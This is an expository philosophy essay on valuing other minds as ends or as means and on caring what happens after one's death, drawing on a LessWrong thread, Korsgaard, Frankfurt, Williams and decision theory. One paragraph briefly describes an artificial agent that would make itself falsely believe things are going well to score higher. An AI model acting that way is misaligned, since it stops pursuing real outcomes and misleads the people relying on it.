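# Valuing other minds as ends or as means, and caring what happens to them after one's own death

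## A wish for others to live on after one's own death

Many people want the world to go well after they have died. Parents want their children to be happy, and some people want the human species, or thinking life of any kind, to last for millions of years. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such wishes make sense, given that the person who has them will not live to see them come true. This is part of a wider argument in ethics about whether people value other minds as ends, for their own sake, or only as means, for what those minds bring about.

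### The exchange on LessWrong

A short discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making, is an informal example of the disagreement. The user DataPacRat started it on 18 December 2012 under the title "Caring about what happens after you die". It received 52 comments, according to GreaterWrong (2012), a site that republishes the forum.

DataPacRat had had much the same conversation several times. They would say that they wanted to live forever but, failing that, would still like "some sort of sapience to keep on living". The other person would answer, "Yeah, so? You'll be dead, so how/why should you care?" DataPacRat had tried replying that it is their present self who cares which future comes about. This failed every time, so they asked the forum for a better way to put it.

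Someone suggested asking the doubter what he thinks of wills and of having children, and whether he cares about anything at all. A commenter then volunteered to play such a doubter, named Bob. Bob does not intend to have children and thinks people who want them are wrong, though he grants that a will is sensible for anyone who has children. He wants to maximise his own utility. Some actions give him "warm fuzzies", the forum's slang for the pleasant feeling that comes with a kind act, but he knows his brain is full of biases, so that feeling alone does not persuade him to act.

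Bob is harder to argue with than the people DataPacRat had been talking to, because he can explain away his own kind impulses as biases. But a bias is a tendency to make mistakes, and whether an impulse to help a stranger is a mistake depends on what Bob wants. If he wants only his own good, an impulse that leaves him worse off is a mistake, but if he also wants the stranger to do well, the same impulse is working properly. Bob therefore can't show that he wants only his own good by calling the impulse a bias, because calling it that already assumes he wants nothing else.

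Later in the thread, two participants tried to work out exactly where the sides differed. One suspected that concern for the time after death must serve some other goal. The other asked how events after a death could be a means to anything before it, since causes do not run backwards. Such events cannot, but the *expectation* of a good future can comfort someone who is still alive. A person could also want one thing after their death as a means to another, just as nickel would be a means to paperclips for a machine built to make them. The second participant added that having preferences about the time after death was not their goal. They had preferences, and some of these concerned that time. The disagreement with Bob was therefore about terminal goals, which *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes as things desirable without regard to their further consequences.

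### A desire and its object

DataPacRat's answer about the present self is correct, but it depends on an unstated distinction between a desire and its object, which is the state of affairs that must hold for the desire to be fulfilled.

*is there value after death* (2008), a blog post, responds to an overheard conversation about insurance in which one speaker wondered whether atheists, who expect no afterlife, could care about anything that happens after they die. According to the post, a "desire that P" is a brain state that motivates someone to make P true, and for many desires, P can be true after that person has died. For example, a parent's desire that "my children are healthy and happy" can be fulfilled after the parent's death, so a parent can have a reason to die protecting them.

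Suppose someone in 2012 wants there to be thinking beings in 3012. The person has this desire while alive in 2012, and it affects what they do that year, even though what they want lies a thousand years later. The objection "You'll be dead" shows only that they won't want anything in 3012.

Philosophers normally describe a want by a statement that would be true if the want were satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers take the things people prefer to be propositions, whereas economists commonly think of them as bundles of goods. The proposition "There are thinking beings in 3012" can express a wish for others to live on, but it is awkward to describe that wish as a preference for a bundle of goods.

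Switching to the most widely held kind of theory of desire does not seem to help the doubter. On this kind of theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A living person can be disposed to act to bring about something in the year 3012. The blogger of 2008 hopes that descendants of humans will still exist when the Andromeda galaxy runs into the Milky Way, billions of years from now, and gives the post itself as an example of acting on that hope, since it might persuade others to work for the same thing. Action-based theories have trouble with some wishes, such as the wish never to have been born, because no action could help. A wish about later generations is easier for them to explain, since people can act on it while they live.

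A rival theory seems to fit Bob's position better, because it defines desire in terms of pleasure. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. But a living person feels this pleasure, in response to how things seem now. DataPacRat could be glad today to learn that an asteroid will miss the Earth in 3012, and that gladness would still be about the Earth in 3012.

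Some of the trouble comes from the word "satisfaction". In everyday speech it means a feeling, and on the atheist's view nobody has feelings after death. Philosophers usually use the word differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* defines a desire as satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person desires it to be. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) surveys the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what they want, and notes that standard versions require no feeling of fulfilment. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020) argues that there are several distinct concepts of satisfaction. Anyone who infers "your desire can never be satisfied" from "you will never feel satisfied" has probably switched between two of these concepts.

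Heathwood reports a more serious worry from the philosopher L. W. Sumner. People have desires about places and times so remote that fulfilling those desires will have no discernible effect on them, and it is hard to see how this could make their lives go better. Sumner's worry is about benefit, as is Epicurus's ancient argument that death is nothing to the dead. DataPacRat had asked for a future with minds in it but had not claimed to benefit from one. Someone could accept that thinking life in 3012 does DataPacRat no good and still agree that DataPacRat wants it.

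### Utility and pleasure

Bob says that he wants to maximise his own utility, but the word has two meanings, and the difference matters in this dispute. Friedman explains in *Utility* that in philosophy it means something close to pleasure or happiness. In economics it describes what a person chooses, so if an apple has more utility to someone than an orange, that person will take the apple. Economists expect the two to go together most of the time, because people usually choose what makes them happy, but they do not equate them.

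Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, examines an argument for treating them as the same. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically by someone's preferences. De Blanc calls it "perception-determined" if it depends only on the signals that a mind receives from the world, as "pleasure minus pain" does and "number of living humans" does not. The argument starts from the fact that the outside world affects a person's decisions only through the state of that person's mind. Supposedly it follows that people can only compare the experiences they expect to have when they choose. If a woman says that she would die to save others, a defender of the argument will reply that she must expect enormous satisfaction in her last moments. De Blanc doubts that a brain can fit a lifetime's satisfaction into a few moments, but admits that he has no good reference for this.

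The better reply is to look at how the calculation goes. Someone considering a plan *a* imagines the various histories *h* that might follow, gives each a value *U(h)*, and weights each value by how probable that history is under the plan:

EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

All of this takes place in the person's head. The histories themselves do not. Another forum post, *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, describes the utility function as ranging over "entire world histories", and *U* can depend on anything in them, including how many people there are and whether they have ice cream. A perception-determined function is the special case in which the value of a history is a sum of one's own experiences:

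V(h) = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

Each *e* is the person's pleasure minus pain at one moment, and *T* is the last moment of the person's life. If two histories are identical up to *T*, but humanity dies out the next day in one and lasts another million years in the other, *V* must assign them the same value, while *U* can assign them different values. Decision theory doesn't favour *V*, because, as de Blanc points out, preferences calculated from any features of the future still meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice between gambles.

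One commenter objected that a function of the world is still a function of perceptions, because people have only sense data to go on and must reconstruct the world from it before they can evaluate it. This is true of the evidence, since the probabilities in the formula depend on what the person has perceived so far. But it does not follow that what the person values is their future perceptions. An astronomer's theory is about a star, even though she knows the star only by the light that reaches her telescope.

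*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) raises the same problem for an artificial agent. Suppose a programmer has the agent choose the action after which it expects its own utility calculation to give the highest result. The agent would then have a reason to make itself falsely believe that things are going very well, if that belief scored higher than any real outcome it could achieve.

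In a case from the comments on de Blanc's post, your best friend is dying and you can choose one of two pills. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died. With pill B he dies, but you will believe that he recovered and moved far away, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Suppose, for illustration, that your own feelings over the rest of your life come to −50 with pill A and +50 with pill B, and that your friend's recovery is worth 200 to you in itself. Pill A then has a utility of 150 and pill B a utility of 50. Choosing pill A maximises your utility, even though it gives you 100 fewer units of pleasure.

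The numbers show that choosing pill A is consistent, though they don't prove what people would really choose. Most readers will probably feel drawn to pill A. *After the Meteor Strike*, in the London Review of Books, gives the more familiar example of people who care that their lovers are faithful and would not settle for lovers who are merely excellent at hiding affairs. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* builds the separation into a formal model, which has one symbol for a person's own welfare and assumes that the person need not be trying to maximise it.

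Bob's claim therefore depends on which sense of utility he means. In the economist's sense, DataPacRat maximises utility just as much as Bob does, provided that DataPacRat's preferences are consistent, and there is nothing to argue about. If Bob means pleasure, he has said what he wants but given DataPacRat no reason to want the same. His remark about warm fuzzies is also incomplete, because discounting the glow of a good deed, as he does, doesn't settle whether the people it helps matter. *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* distinguishes that glow from the amount of good the deed does ("utilons"): a cheque for $10 million to a breast-cancer charity won't bring the euphoria of turning a single life around in person.

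### Sapient and sentient beings

DataPacRat's wish was for sapience, which people often confuse with sentience. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky roughly define sentience as the capacity for felt experience, such as pain and suffering. They define sapience as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. On a common view, many animals are sentient and so count morally to some degree, but only human beings are sapient and count for more. The distinction is not sharp, because human infants do not meet the criteria for sapience and great apes may have some of its elements.

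The choice of word changes what would fulfil the wish. A civilisation of reasoning creatures unrelated to humanity would be enough for DataPacRat, but a planet of contented mice would not. That civilisation would disappoint the blogger of 2008, who wants beings descended from humans. The definition of sapience also does not include feeling. Read strictly, DataPacRat's wish would come true in a universe of reasoners who never enjoy or suffer anything, though probably few people who share the wish have that in mind.

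### Three questions in one reply

"How/why should you care?" combines several questions. The "how" part is about whether a person can care now about a time after their own death. They can, because a desire held now can be about a later time, and the person has to be alive only while they hold the desire.

DataPacRat might explain this wish by saying that they value other minds as ends. That explains it only if valuing others as ends commits a person to caring what happens to them after the person dies. This needs a separate argument, because a woman might want her friends to flourish for their own sake, but only while she is alive.

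Bob's talk of bias raises the factual question of whether people value others as ends and extend that concern past their own deaths. Either attitude can occur without the other, so evidence of one does not establish both. For example, *is there value after death* mentions the desire to be remembered by future generations, but a person with this desire may care about those generations only as an audience. Someone who sends money to flood victims today may be acting entirely for their sake, without thinking about the next century.

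The same post treats it as obvious that atheists care what happens to their children after they themselves die, and concludes that people do not value only experiences. If the observation is right, such caring is possible, because people already do it. Bob would dispute the observation. He could say that the parents want the present pleasure of picturing their children safe. Most of what parents do fits both explanations. Telling them apart requires cases like that of the pills, in which someone must choose between the comforting belief that another person is safe and that person's actual safety.

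## Valuing other minds as ends and as means

To value something as an end, or terminally, is to value it for its own sake. To value something only as a means, or instrumentally, is to value it solely for what one expects it to bring about. A parent who wants a child to be safe and a parent who wants the comfort of believing the child is safe will usually do the same things, but they value different things as ends.

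A person can value the same thing both as an end and as a means. *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (Korsgaard 1986) quotes a passage of Plato's *Republic* in which Socrates places justice among the things that a happy man must love both for themselves and for their results. Similarly, a woman may enjoy her brother's jokes and also want him to do well for his own sake. To find out whether she wants this for his sake, one would have to ask how much she would still care about him if he stopped being funny.

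### How instrumental value depends on terminal value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, explains the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with the example of a woman who has pneumonia. Her brother wants to give her penicillin and wants to save her life. English uses "want" for both, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. He values her survival as an end in itself.

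Yudkowsky admits that this leaves a difficulty. If curing her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would let her die, so his wish to save her seems to depend on consequences after all. Yudkowsky's solution is to describe an idealised decision-maker who assigns utilities only to outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected utility, the same probability-weighted sum as in the formula for plans above. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it:

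EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The brother's terminal values enter this calculation only through the utilities, which are about his sister. The penicillin has no utility of its own. Its value to him of 0.6, the difference between the two results, comes entirely from the value of her survival and his beliefs about the drug. If he came to believe the probabilities were reversed, penicillin would be worth −0.6 to him, though he would love his sister as much as before.

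The black hole is no longer a problem, because an outcome includes everything that follows from the action. "She recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and the Earth is destroyed" are different outcomes. Her recovery can add to the utility of both, even though the loss of the Earth outweighs it in the second. A terminal value therefore doesn't have to win every conflict, or even be important. *The Reasons of Love*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, mentions his example of wanting an ice cream simply for the pleasure of eating it, which does not mean that he cares about it.

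In Yudkowsky's model, instrumental values appear only once a planner divides a plan into steps, not in the simplest version, where actions lead directly to outcomes. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket will want to get into the car, because driving usually gets them there. But they won't rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in, and they will put the keys away if they hear that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate. People stop valuing a mere means when they learn that it no longer leads to what they want. A man who visits his aunt only for the inheritance will stop when he finds out she has left everything to a museum.

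### Ends that depend on a condition

Many philosophers contrast instrumental value with "intrinsic" value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argues that this contrast conflates two distinctions. The first, between ends and means, concerns how people value things. The second, between intrinsic and extrinsic value, concerns where a thing's value comes from. A thing has intrinsic value if it has that value in itself, and extrinsic value if the value comes from another source, such as the thing's relations to people.

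Something can therefore be an end for someone without having its value in itself. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it kept the cold out better, and they might list the coat with travel and adventure among the things they have always wanted. But they can want the coat for its own sake only under certain conditions, since nobody would think about coats if human beings did not feel the cold.

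A condition for valuing something need not be the purpose of valuing it. Korsgaard's essay on Aristotle and Kant gives the example of reading detective stories in the evening. People read them partly because they get tired and cannot work all the time, and they might not bother if they never needed rest. But given that they need to relax, they read the stories for the pleasure of reading them, whereas they go to the dentist only for the result.

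In *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) applies the same idea to people. He describes love as, roughly, a disinterested concern for the flourishing of what one loves. The beloved's interests have this importance to the lover only because he loves her, but he wants her to flourish for her own sake, not so that his love will have an object. Frankfurt says that he loved his children before he knew much about their merits, and that they are precious to him because he loves them.

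Tucker disputes Korsgaard's examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, arguing that the coat cannot be good as an end. Its value depends on the value of keeping warm, and a thing good for its own sake cannot owe its goodness to the goodness of something else. This may well be right about coats, but it is less of a problem for conditional concern about people. A man may care about a colleague only because they became friends over years of work, but he need not think that her welfare matters because the work was valuable. The work explains how he came to care. Concern can also depend on other conditions, including that the person who cares is still alive.

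Korsgaard's two distinctions also concern different things. In *Distinguished Distinctions*, a discussion on an ancient philosophy blog, the philosopher Michael Pakaluk (2007) agreed with a commenter that one is about how people value things and the other about what value things have. He suspected a deeper problem behind the mismatch. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, removes the mismatch by drawing both distinctions twice, once for the value things have and once for the ways people value them. Penicillin, for example, had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it, and a schemer may treat a person who has value in herself as a mere tool.

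Langton also noticed that people can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it as a means. Her example is Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, because of the ring's connection to it and regardless of the ring's effects. People can value other minds this way too. Someone might look after a dead friend's son purely for the friend's sake, without expecting to gain anything and without caring much about the boy himself.

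### Whether reason requires valuing others as ends

Langton's schemer shows that the worth of other people does not determine how someone values them. Some followers of Kant have tried to connect the two. In Korsgaard's version, which Langton quotes, people who regard their actions as rational must regard their ends as good. In doing so, they credit themselves with the power to make things good by choosing them, and they must credit other people with the same power and the same worth. If this argument works, Bob, the doubter in the LessWrong discussion, is committed to valuing other minds as ends simply because he has ends of his own.

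Langton doubts nearly every step, and in particular thinks that someone could claim this power for themselves without granting it to others. Korsgaard reports that readers of her work have raised a similar doubt, asking why someone cannot value only his own humanity. Frankfurt thinks it is hopeless to look for a proof that reason requires particular final ends, because people do not reason their way into love. The step from oneself to others looks like the weakest part of the Kantian argument. If that step fails, Bob may be cold, but he isn't making a logical mistake, and neither is someone who values others as ends.

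### The substitution test

It is easy to mistake a means for an end when the two reliably occur together. *Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) recommends thought experiments that separate them. For other minds, one can imagine replacing a person with something else that would have all the same effects on oneself, and ask whether the replacement would be just as good. This test is more useful if one also imagines that the original person is worse off after the exchange and that one will never find out.

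A patient may worry about his doctor's health, but Frankfurt points out that a person can care about someone else's well-being just because she has to be in good shape to be helpful. Suppose the clinic unfairly dismisses the doctor and an equally good one takes over. If the patient has no objection once he knows his treatment will be the same, he valued her as a means, but if he is sorry for her, he valued her at least partly as an end.

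A doctor can also value her patients as ends or as means. In discussing Aristotle, Korsgaard imagines that medical science has taught everyone to stay healthy through simple diet and exercise. A doctor who values her patients as ends would welcome this, even if she loved her work and was sad to lose it, while one who values them only as occasions for using her skill would prefer them to keep falling ill. Aristotle similarly thought that a man who turned his friends into enemies in order to have a battle would seem absolutely murderous.

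Suppose a pianist cannot tell real applause from a recording. If she wants only the feeling of being admired, an empty hall with a good recording will do. Many pianists would refuse the recording because they want people to be listening. But a pianist who insists on real listeners may still not value them as ends. Any admiring crowd might satisfy her, and she might not care if they all went home to miserable lives. Valuing other minds as ends requires wanting something for them, not just wanting them to exist.

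A friend is usually harder to replace. McKeever (2019), in *What Can We Learn about Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account*, gives the example of a couple, Josie and Jason. Jason is funny and politically active, and his brother Jerry is more so. If Josie loved Jason for these qualities, she ought to prefer Jerry. If she loves Jason in Frankfurt's sense, she won't leave him for Jerry, and she wouldn't accept even an exact duplicate in his place. Friendship often works the same way. Someone may choose a friend for her wit and still not want to exchange her for a wittier one.

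Suppose that someone secretly replaces a couple's son with a perfect copy and sends the real boy to live in misery abroad. The couple will have exactly the same experiences as if he had never been taken. Nearly all parents would say beforehand that this would be a disaster, and would give what happens to the boy as their reason. People are often wrong about their own motives, so this answer doesn't prove that parents value their son as an end, but it is what one would expect if they do.

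A stranger born in 200 years is in one way the simplest case, because nothing she does can affect anyone alive today. Only their present thought of her can affect them, so the substitute for her is a firm but false belief that she will have a good life. Someone who would be just as content with the false belief values the comforting thought. Someone who wants her life to actually be good may value her as an end. They may also value her as a means to something after their death, for example if they hope later generations will finish their work.

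### Limits of the test

*How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) gives reasons not to rely on replaceability alone to tell whether someone values a thing for its own sake. People can value something for its own sake and still accept a replacement. Someone may enjoy a song on the radio for its own sake but be just as happy to hear it a few minutes later. The same can be true of concern for people. Frankfurt describes a person who helps the sick or the poor for their own sakes without caring which of them he helps. He would accept helping a different needy person instead, but not a pleasant illusion of having helped.

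A person can also refuse a replacement for something they don't value for its own sake. In Tenen's example, a woman called Candace loses a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. Candace cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, but she wouldn't accept another ring because it wouldn't connect her partner with the past. Likewise, someone guarding a friend's son might reject any exchange for the boy only because the friend loves him. So a person's refusal of a substitute doesn't by itself show for whose sake they refuse it.

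Strong feelings about something don't show that a person values it for its own sake either. Tenen mentions drivers who scowl at a broken-down car and slam the hood, although they value it only for getting about. He looks instead at why people respond as they do. On his account, people value one thing for the sake of another when, roughly, they are disposed to want it to contribute to the other, and to treat this desire as a reason to acquire it, protect it and so on. They value it for its own sake when they see reasons for similar responses without this further aim. For example, a patient may want a doctor to stay healthy for the sake of his next appointment, while the doctor's husband may want the same thing without any such aim.

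### Company and the companion

People can want company for its own sake. Someone who has just moved to a new city may want friends around him, and not just as a means to better health or a better job. Company is then one of his terminal values. But the good company he wants is still a part of his own life. Valuing a companion as an end means wanting *her* life to go well, including the parts that don't involve him.

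*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post that builds on Korsgaard's work, adds a distinction between things that a person values for their own sake. Such a thing may be the ultimate object of concern, on whose behalf the person has reason to act, or it may add value to something larger. Company adds value to the man's own life, while a companion can be someone on whose behalf he acts. This distinction fits Korsgaard's more recent argument, in *The Natural History of the Good* (2025), that everything good must be good for someone. Having company is good for the man, and his friend's success is good for her.

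Valuing a friend's company and valuing her welfare can lead a man to hope for different things when she is offered a better job abroad. Suppose that if she left, he would lose 10 units of value from her company and her own life would improve by 20. If he values only her company, her leaving is worth −10 to him, and he will hope that she turns the job down. If he gives equal weight to her welfare, it is worth −10 + 20 = 10, and he will hope that she accepts, though he will miss her. In both cases he values her company as an end rather than as a means, but in the first he doesn't value *her* as an end.

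The difference also bears on death. When a man dies, his time with his friends ends, but their lives can still get better or worse.

### How a desire began and what it is for

Someone can come to value as an end what they first valued as a means. *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of someone who wants a dog for companionship. At first, any friendly dog would do. Ten years later, the owner may refuse to swap the dog, now old and half-deaf, for a livelier one, and may pay for an operation that will give it a comfortable year even though this means a lot of trouble for the owner.

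John Stuart Mill described this kind of change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is originally worth only what it will buy, but many people come to want it for itself, and some would rather have it than spend it. Mill held that for them money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it. He used the example to explain how people can come to love virtue for its own sake. The sociologist Georg Simmel also wrote at length about money, and *Preparing For Something That Never Happens* presents money as the leading example of a means that has changed places with an end.

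Korsgaard and Langton both think the lover of money makes a mistake, but it does not follow that everyone who turns a means into an end is mistaken. An employer who hires a woman for her skills and later comes to care how her life goes has not misjudged her as a miser misjudges money. Mill's example of the love of money is also more like wanting someone's company than caring about the companion, since a miser wants to *have* money and nobody wants money to flourish. An employer who comes to value an employee as an end acquires a desire about the employee's life.

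Evolution raises a similar problem over a longer period. Natural selection favoured parents who looked after their young, because those parents left more descendants. This helps explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't mean they love them as a means of spreading their genes. On the definition above, people value something instrumentally because of what they *expect* it to bring about, and most parents have no expectation about their genes in mind when they comfort a crying child.

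On Yudkowsky's model, the value of a mere means changes with a person's beliefs about its effects, which suggests a way to check whether something is valued only as a means. If parents loved their daughter only as a way to pass on their genes, they would lose interest in her on learning that she could never have children. Parents do not normally react like that, and adoptive parents love children who never carried their genes. Frankfurt makes a comparable point about the love of life. It presumably results from natural selection, but people do not need to see some further value in their lives to want to keep them.

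### When it is useful to have ends

Frankfurt raises a subtler doubt about the purity of love, because having ends is useful to the person who has them. He quotes Aristotle's remark that desire is "empty and vain" unless people want some things for their own sake. Someone who wanted everything only for the sake of something else would never have a reason to begin. Frankfurt adds that such a person would be dreadfully bored. In boredom, he says, attention fades, people stop noticing differences, and at the limit conscious life ends. He therefore regards the need to avoid boredom as a form of the instinct for self-preservation.

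In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) starts from the familiar idea that a means gets its value from the end it serves. *Some Mysteries of Love* adds that final ends are useful too, because without them people would have nothing worthwhile to do. Love is useful in the same way, because a person needs someone or something to love, and whoever fills that need does the lover a service. The lover might therefore seem to be using the person he loves.

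Frankfurt answers with the case of a man who tells a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she is unlikely to conclude that he cares about her only because it makes him feel better. The benefit he describes comes from loving her, and to love her is to care about her for her own sake. If he cared about her only for the benefit, he would not love her, so he would not get the benefit. She can therefore be valuable to him as someone to love only if he already values her as an end.

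The substitution test supports this. Before the man met her, many people could have met his need to love someone. Now that he loves her, he would not accept another woman in her place, even if loving the other woman would give his life as much meaning.

McKeever is less sure that love can be so selfless. Frankfurt also holds that a lover identifies with the beloved and gains when things go well for her. McKeever observes that a lover who takes on someone else's interests seems to gain more ways to benefit, and that people in romantic relationships love partly because of what they get from it. This fairly describes many relationships, but it shows only that people's motives in them are mixed. Josie can enjoy being with Jason, be happy when he succeeds and still want him to succeed for his own sake. Frankfurt's argument shows that these attitudes are compatible, but not that any particular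 person has them. The man in his example might be a fraud, as Frankfurt allows, or sincere but wrong about his own feelings.

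## Whether valuing others as ends entails caring about what follows one's death

If a woman values another person as an end, it doesn't follow from this alone that she must care how he fares after her death. Her death won't make his life matter any less to him, but concluding from this that she must care requires a further premise. People who love someone usually take that premise for granted, so it is easy to overlook.

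Call the woman Ana and make her seventy. Ben is a friend of forty who will probably outlive her. The argument goes like this:

1. Ana values Ben's flourishing as an end.
2. When Ana values something as an end, she does not value it for its effects on her.
3. Ana's death takes away only those effects and her power to act.
4. Therefore, Ana's valuing covers Ben's flourishing after she has died.

Premise 1 just describes Ana. Premise 2 comes from the definition of an end, and a case in Bernard Williams's *Problems of the Self* illustrates it. An old rationalist has a daughter who hopes to enter a convent. Because he loves her, he wants her to have the life she has chosen, but he can't bear the thought of it. So he wants her to become a nun without his knowing, since finding out would only hurt him.

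Premise 3 needs more care, because death also ends Ana's desires. But the conclusion is about what she wants today, and a desire she has today can be about a later time, as DataPacRat's wish was.

### The missing premise

Premise 1 is ambiguous about what Ana wants. She may want Ben to flourish, or she may want him to flourish while she is alive. Either way, she wants something good for Ben and can want it for its own sake.

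The difference is clearer in symbols. Let *b* with a number stand for how well Ben's life goes in a given year, *T* for the last year of Ana's life and *N* for the last year of Ben's. Ana might value a history *h* in either of these ways:

U(h) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N

W(h) = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T

Suppose Ana has ten years left and Ben has forty. She can spend her savings on him now, which would improve his life by 2 units in each of her remaining years, or put the money into a fund that would improve it by 3 units in each of the thirty years after she dies. Spending now adds 20 under both *U* and *W*. The fund adds 90 under *U* but nothing under *W*.

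Neither formula includes Ana's own pleasure. *W* therefore differs from the pleasure-seeker's function discussed earlier, which also stopped at the person's death but added up that person's own experiences. If *W* describes Ana, she might go without heating to help Ben, never tell him, and take no interest in the fund.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of this Ana, and the conclusion is false. A defender of the argument could say that premise 3 is false of her, because her death takes away something else, namely the circumstance in which Ben's life matters to her. But then nobody can know that premise 3 is true of a person without already knowing whether that person's concern stops at death, which is the point in dispute. It is better to state the assumption openly:

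- **Missing premise:** neither the object of Ana's desire nor any condition on that desire requires Ana to be alive.

The argument works with this added, but the definition of valuing something as an end does not supply it. That definition concerns what Ana values Ben's flourishing *for*, and it leaves open which years of his life she has in mind.

### Objects and conditions

The missing premise mentions both an object and a condition because either can limit a desire. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley hold that every desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and the condition under which it applies. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their work, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if one still feels like it. If the person no longer feels like ice cream later and doesn't get one, the earlier desire hasn't been thwarted. McDaniel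 and Bradley describe such a desire as cancelled, and compare it to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails. On their account, an unconditional desire also has a condition, but a trivial one that holds whatever happens.

Ana's desire is survival-conditional if its object is "Ben flourishes" and its condition is "Ana is alive". Her death then cancels the desire, so it is neither frustrated if Ben's life falls apart a year later nor satisfied if he does splendidly.

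Unconditional desires are easily mistaken for conditional ones. The blog post suggests that someone who wants tea, provided there is sugar, really has an unconditional desire for tea *and* sugar, because running out of sugar disappoints them rather than making the matter irrelevant. Similarly, if a grandmother wants to dance at her grandson's wedding but dies the week before, her death frustrates that desire, because her being there was part of what she wanted. A desire that he have a happy wedding, conditional on her being alive, would instead lapse.

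A stronger desire can also outweigh a weaker one without cancelling it. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that the wish for a friend to be happy is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. The blogger replied that he would still want his friend to be happy and would lament the unhappiness, but would want even more to avoid the deaths. Bradley agreed in the comments that outweighing described that case better. So someone who doesn't act on a desire may still have it. If Ana spends everything on getting Ben through an illness and leaves nothing for his old age, she may still want him to have a good old age, but want him to get well more.

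Survival-conditional concern has an odd consequence if thwarted desires count as bad and cancelled ones count for nothing, which the post takes to be the obvious utilitarian view. Suppose Ana's desire for Ben to flourish is conditional on her being alive, and Ben has a disease that will make him miserable from next year. Her desire will be thwarted if she lives but cancelled if she dies this year, so she has some reason to be glad of an early death, even though it would do nothing for Ben. An unconditional desire for him to flourish would give her no such reason, because her death would not cancel it.

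Shaw doubts that desires need separate conditions. The standard argument for them is about Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. He did what he had wanted to do, but it sounds wrong to say that the meal satisfied his earlier desire. Shaw explains this by arguing that "satisfied" can mean two things here. What Tom wanted came true, but eating did not end his desire, as it normally would, because the desire was already over. If Shaw is right and a desire has only one proposition attached to it, "while I am alive" would have to be part of what Ana wants. The original argument would still need the missing premise, which would then be only about the object of her desire.

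### Worlds without the person who wants

Williams in effect repairs the argument. He writes every desire in the form "I want that *p*", where *p* is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. He calls a desire an I-desire if *p* has to mention the person who has the desire, and a non-I desire otherwise. Egoists can have non-I desires too. For example, an egoist may want Smith to pay money into the bank, but only because he himself wants to receive money. If he got it some other way, he would stop caring what Smith did. Williams therefore calls a desire *basically* non-I only if it does not depend on an I-desire.

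Williams's main example is a man with a basically non-I desire that Mary be looked after. What he wants does not include him or imply that he exists, so it could come about without him. Williams invites him to think of two worlds in which he does not exist, as alike as possible except that Mary is looked after in only one. Williams says it must follow from the man's desire that he prefers the world in which she is looked after.

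It does follow, but only because of how Williams describes the desire. If the man had wanted Mary to be looked after during his own lifetime, *p* would have mentioned him, and he could have been indifferent between the two worlds. If desires have conditions as well as objects, Williams also needs to assume that the man's desire isn't conditional on his being alive, since his formula has no separate place for such a condition.

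The comparison also shows only that the man has a preference, and people have many preferences that they would hardly describe as caring. Most people, if asked, would rather that some stranger in the year 2300 be well than ill, and then forget about it. In answer to a question raised in *Desires with Presuppositions*, Bradley said that a desire has something "warmer" that a mere preference lacks, something more like an urge. Ana feels strongly about Ben, but even with the missing premise, the argument does not settle how strongly she feels about each part of his life. His troubles this week might keep her awake, while she only mildly hopes that his eighties will be comfortable.

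A desire can be about the person who has it without requiring that person to be alive. Williams's example is Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to gain a place in history. His desire was about himself, but as someone people would remember. Ana might similarly want Ben to think of her fondly after she dies. So the missing premise is only about Ana's being alive, not about other ways her desire might involve her.

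A desire about the world after one's death also doesn't have to be kind. Williams imagines an eccentric who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral after his death, simply because it would be a striking event. He also describes pure malice, a selfless wish for someone else to come to harm, whether or not one ever hears about it. Someone could, for example, want an enemy's grandchildren to suffer long after his own death.

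Williams elsewhere distinguished conditional desires, which take continued life for granted, from categorical ones. Gorman (2016) illustrates conditional desires with someone who wants to keep wearing youthful clothing if they live into their nineties. This desire gives them no reason to live that long, just as wanting to eat whenever one is hungry gives nobody a reason to stay alive. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel, do not take continued life for granted and can give a person a reason to go on living.

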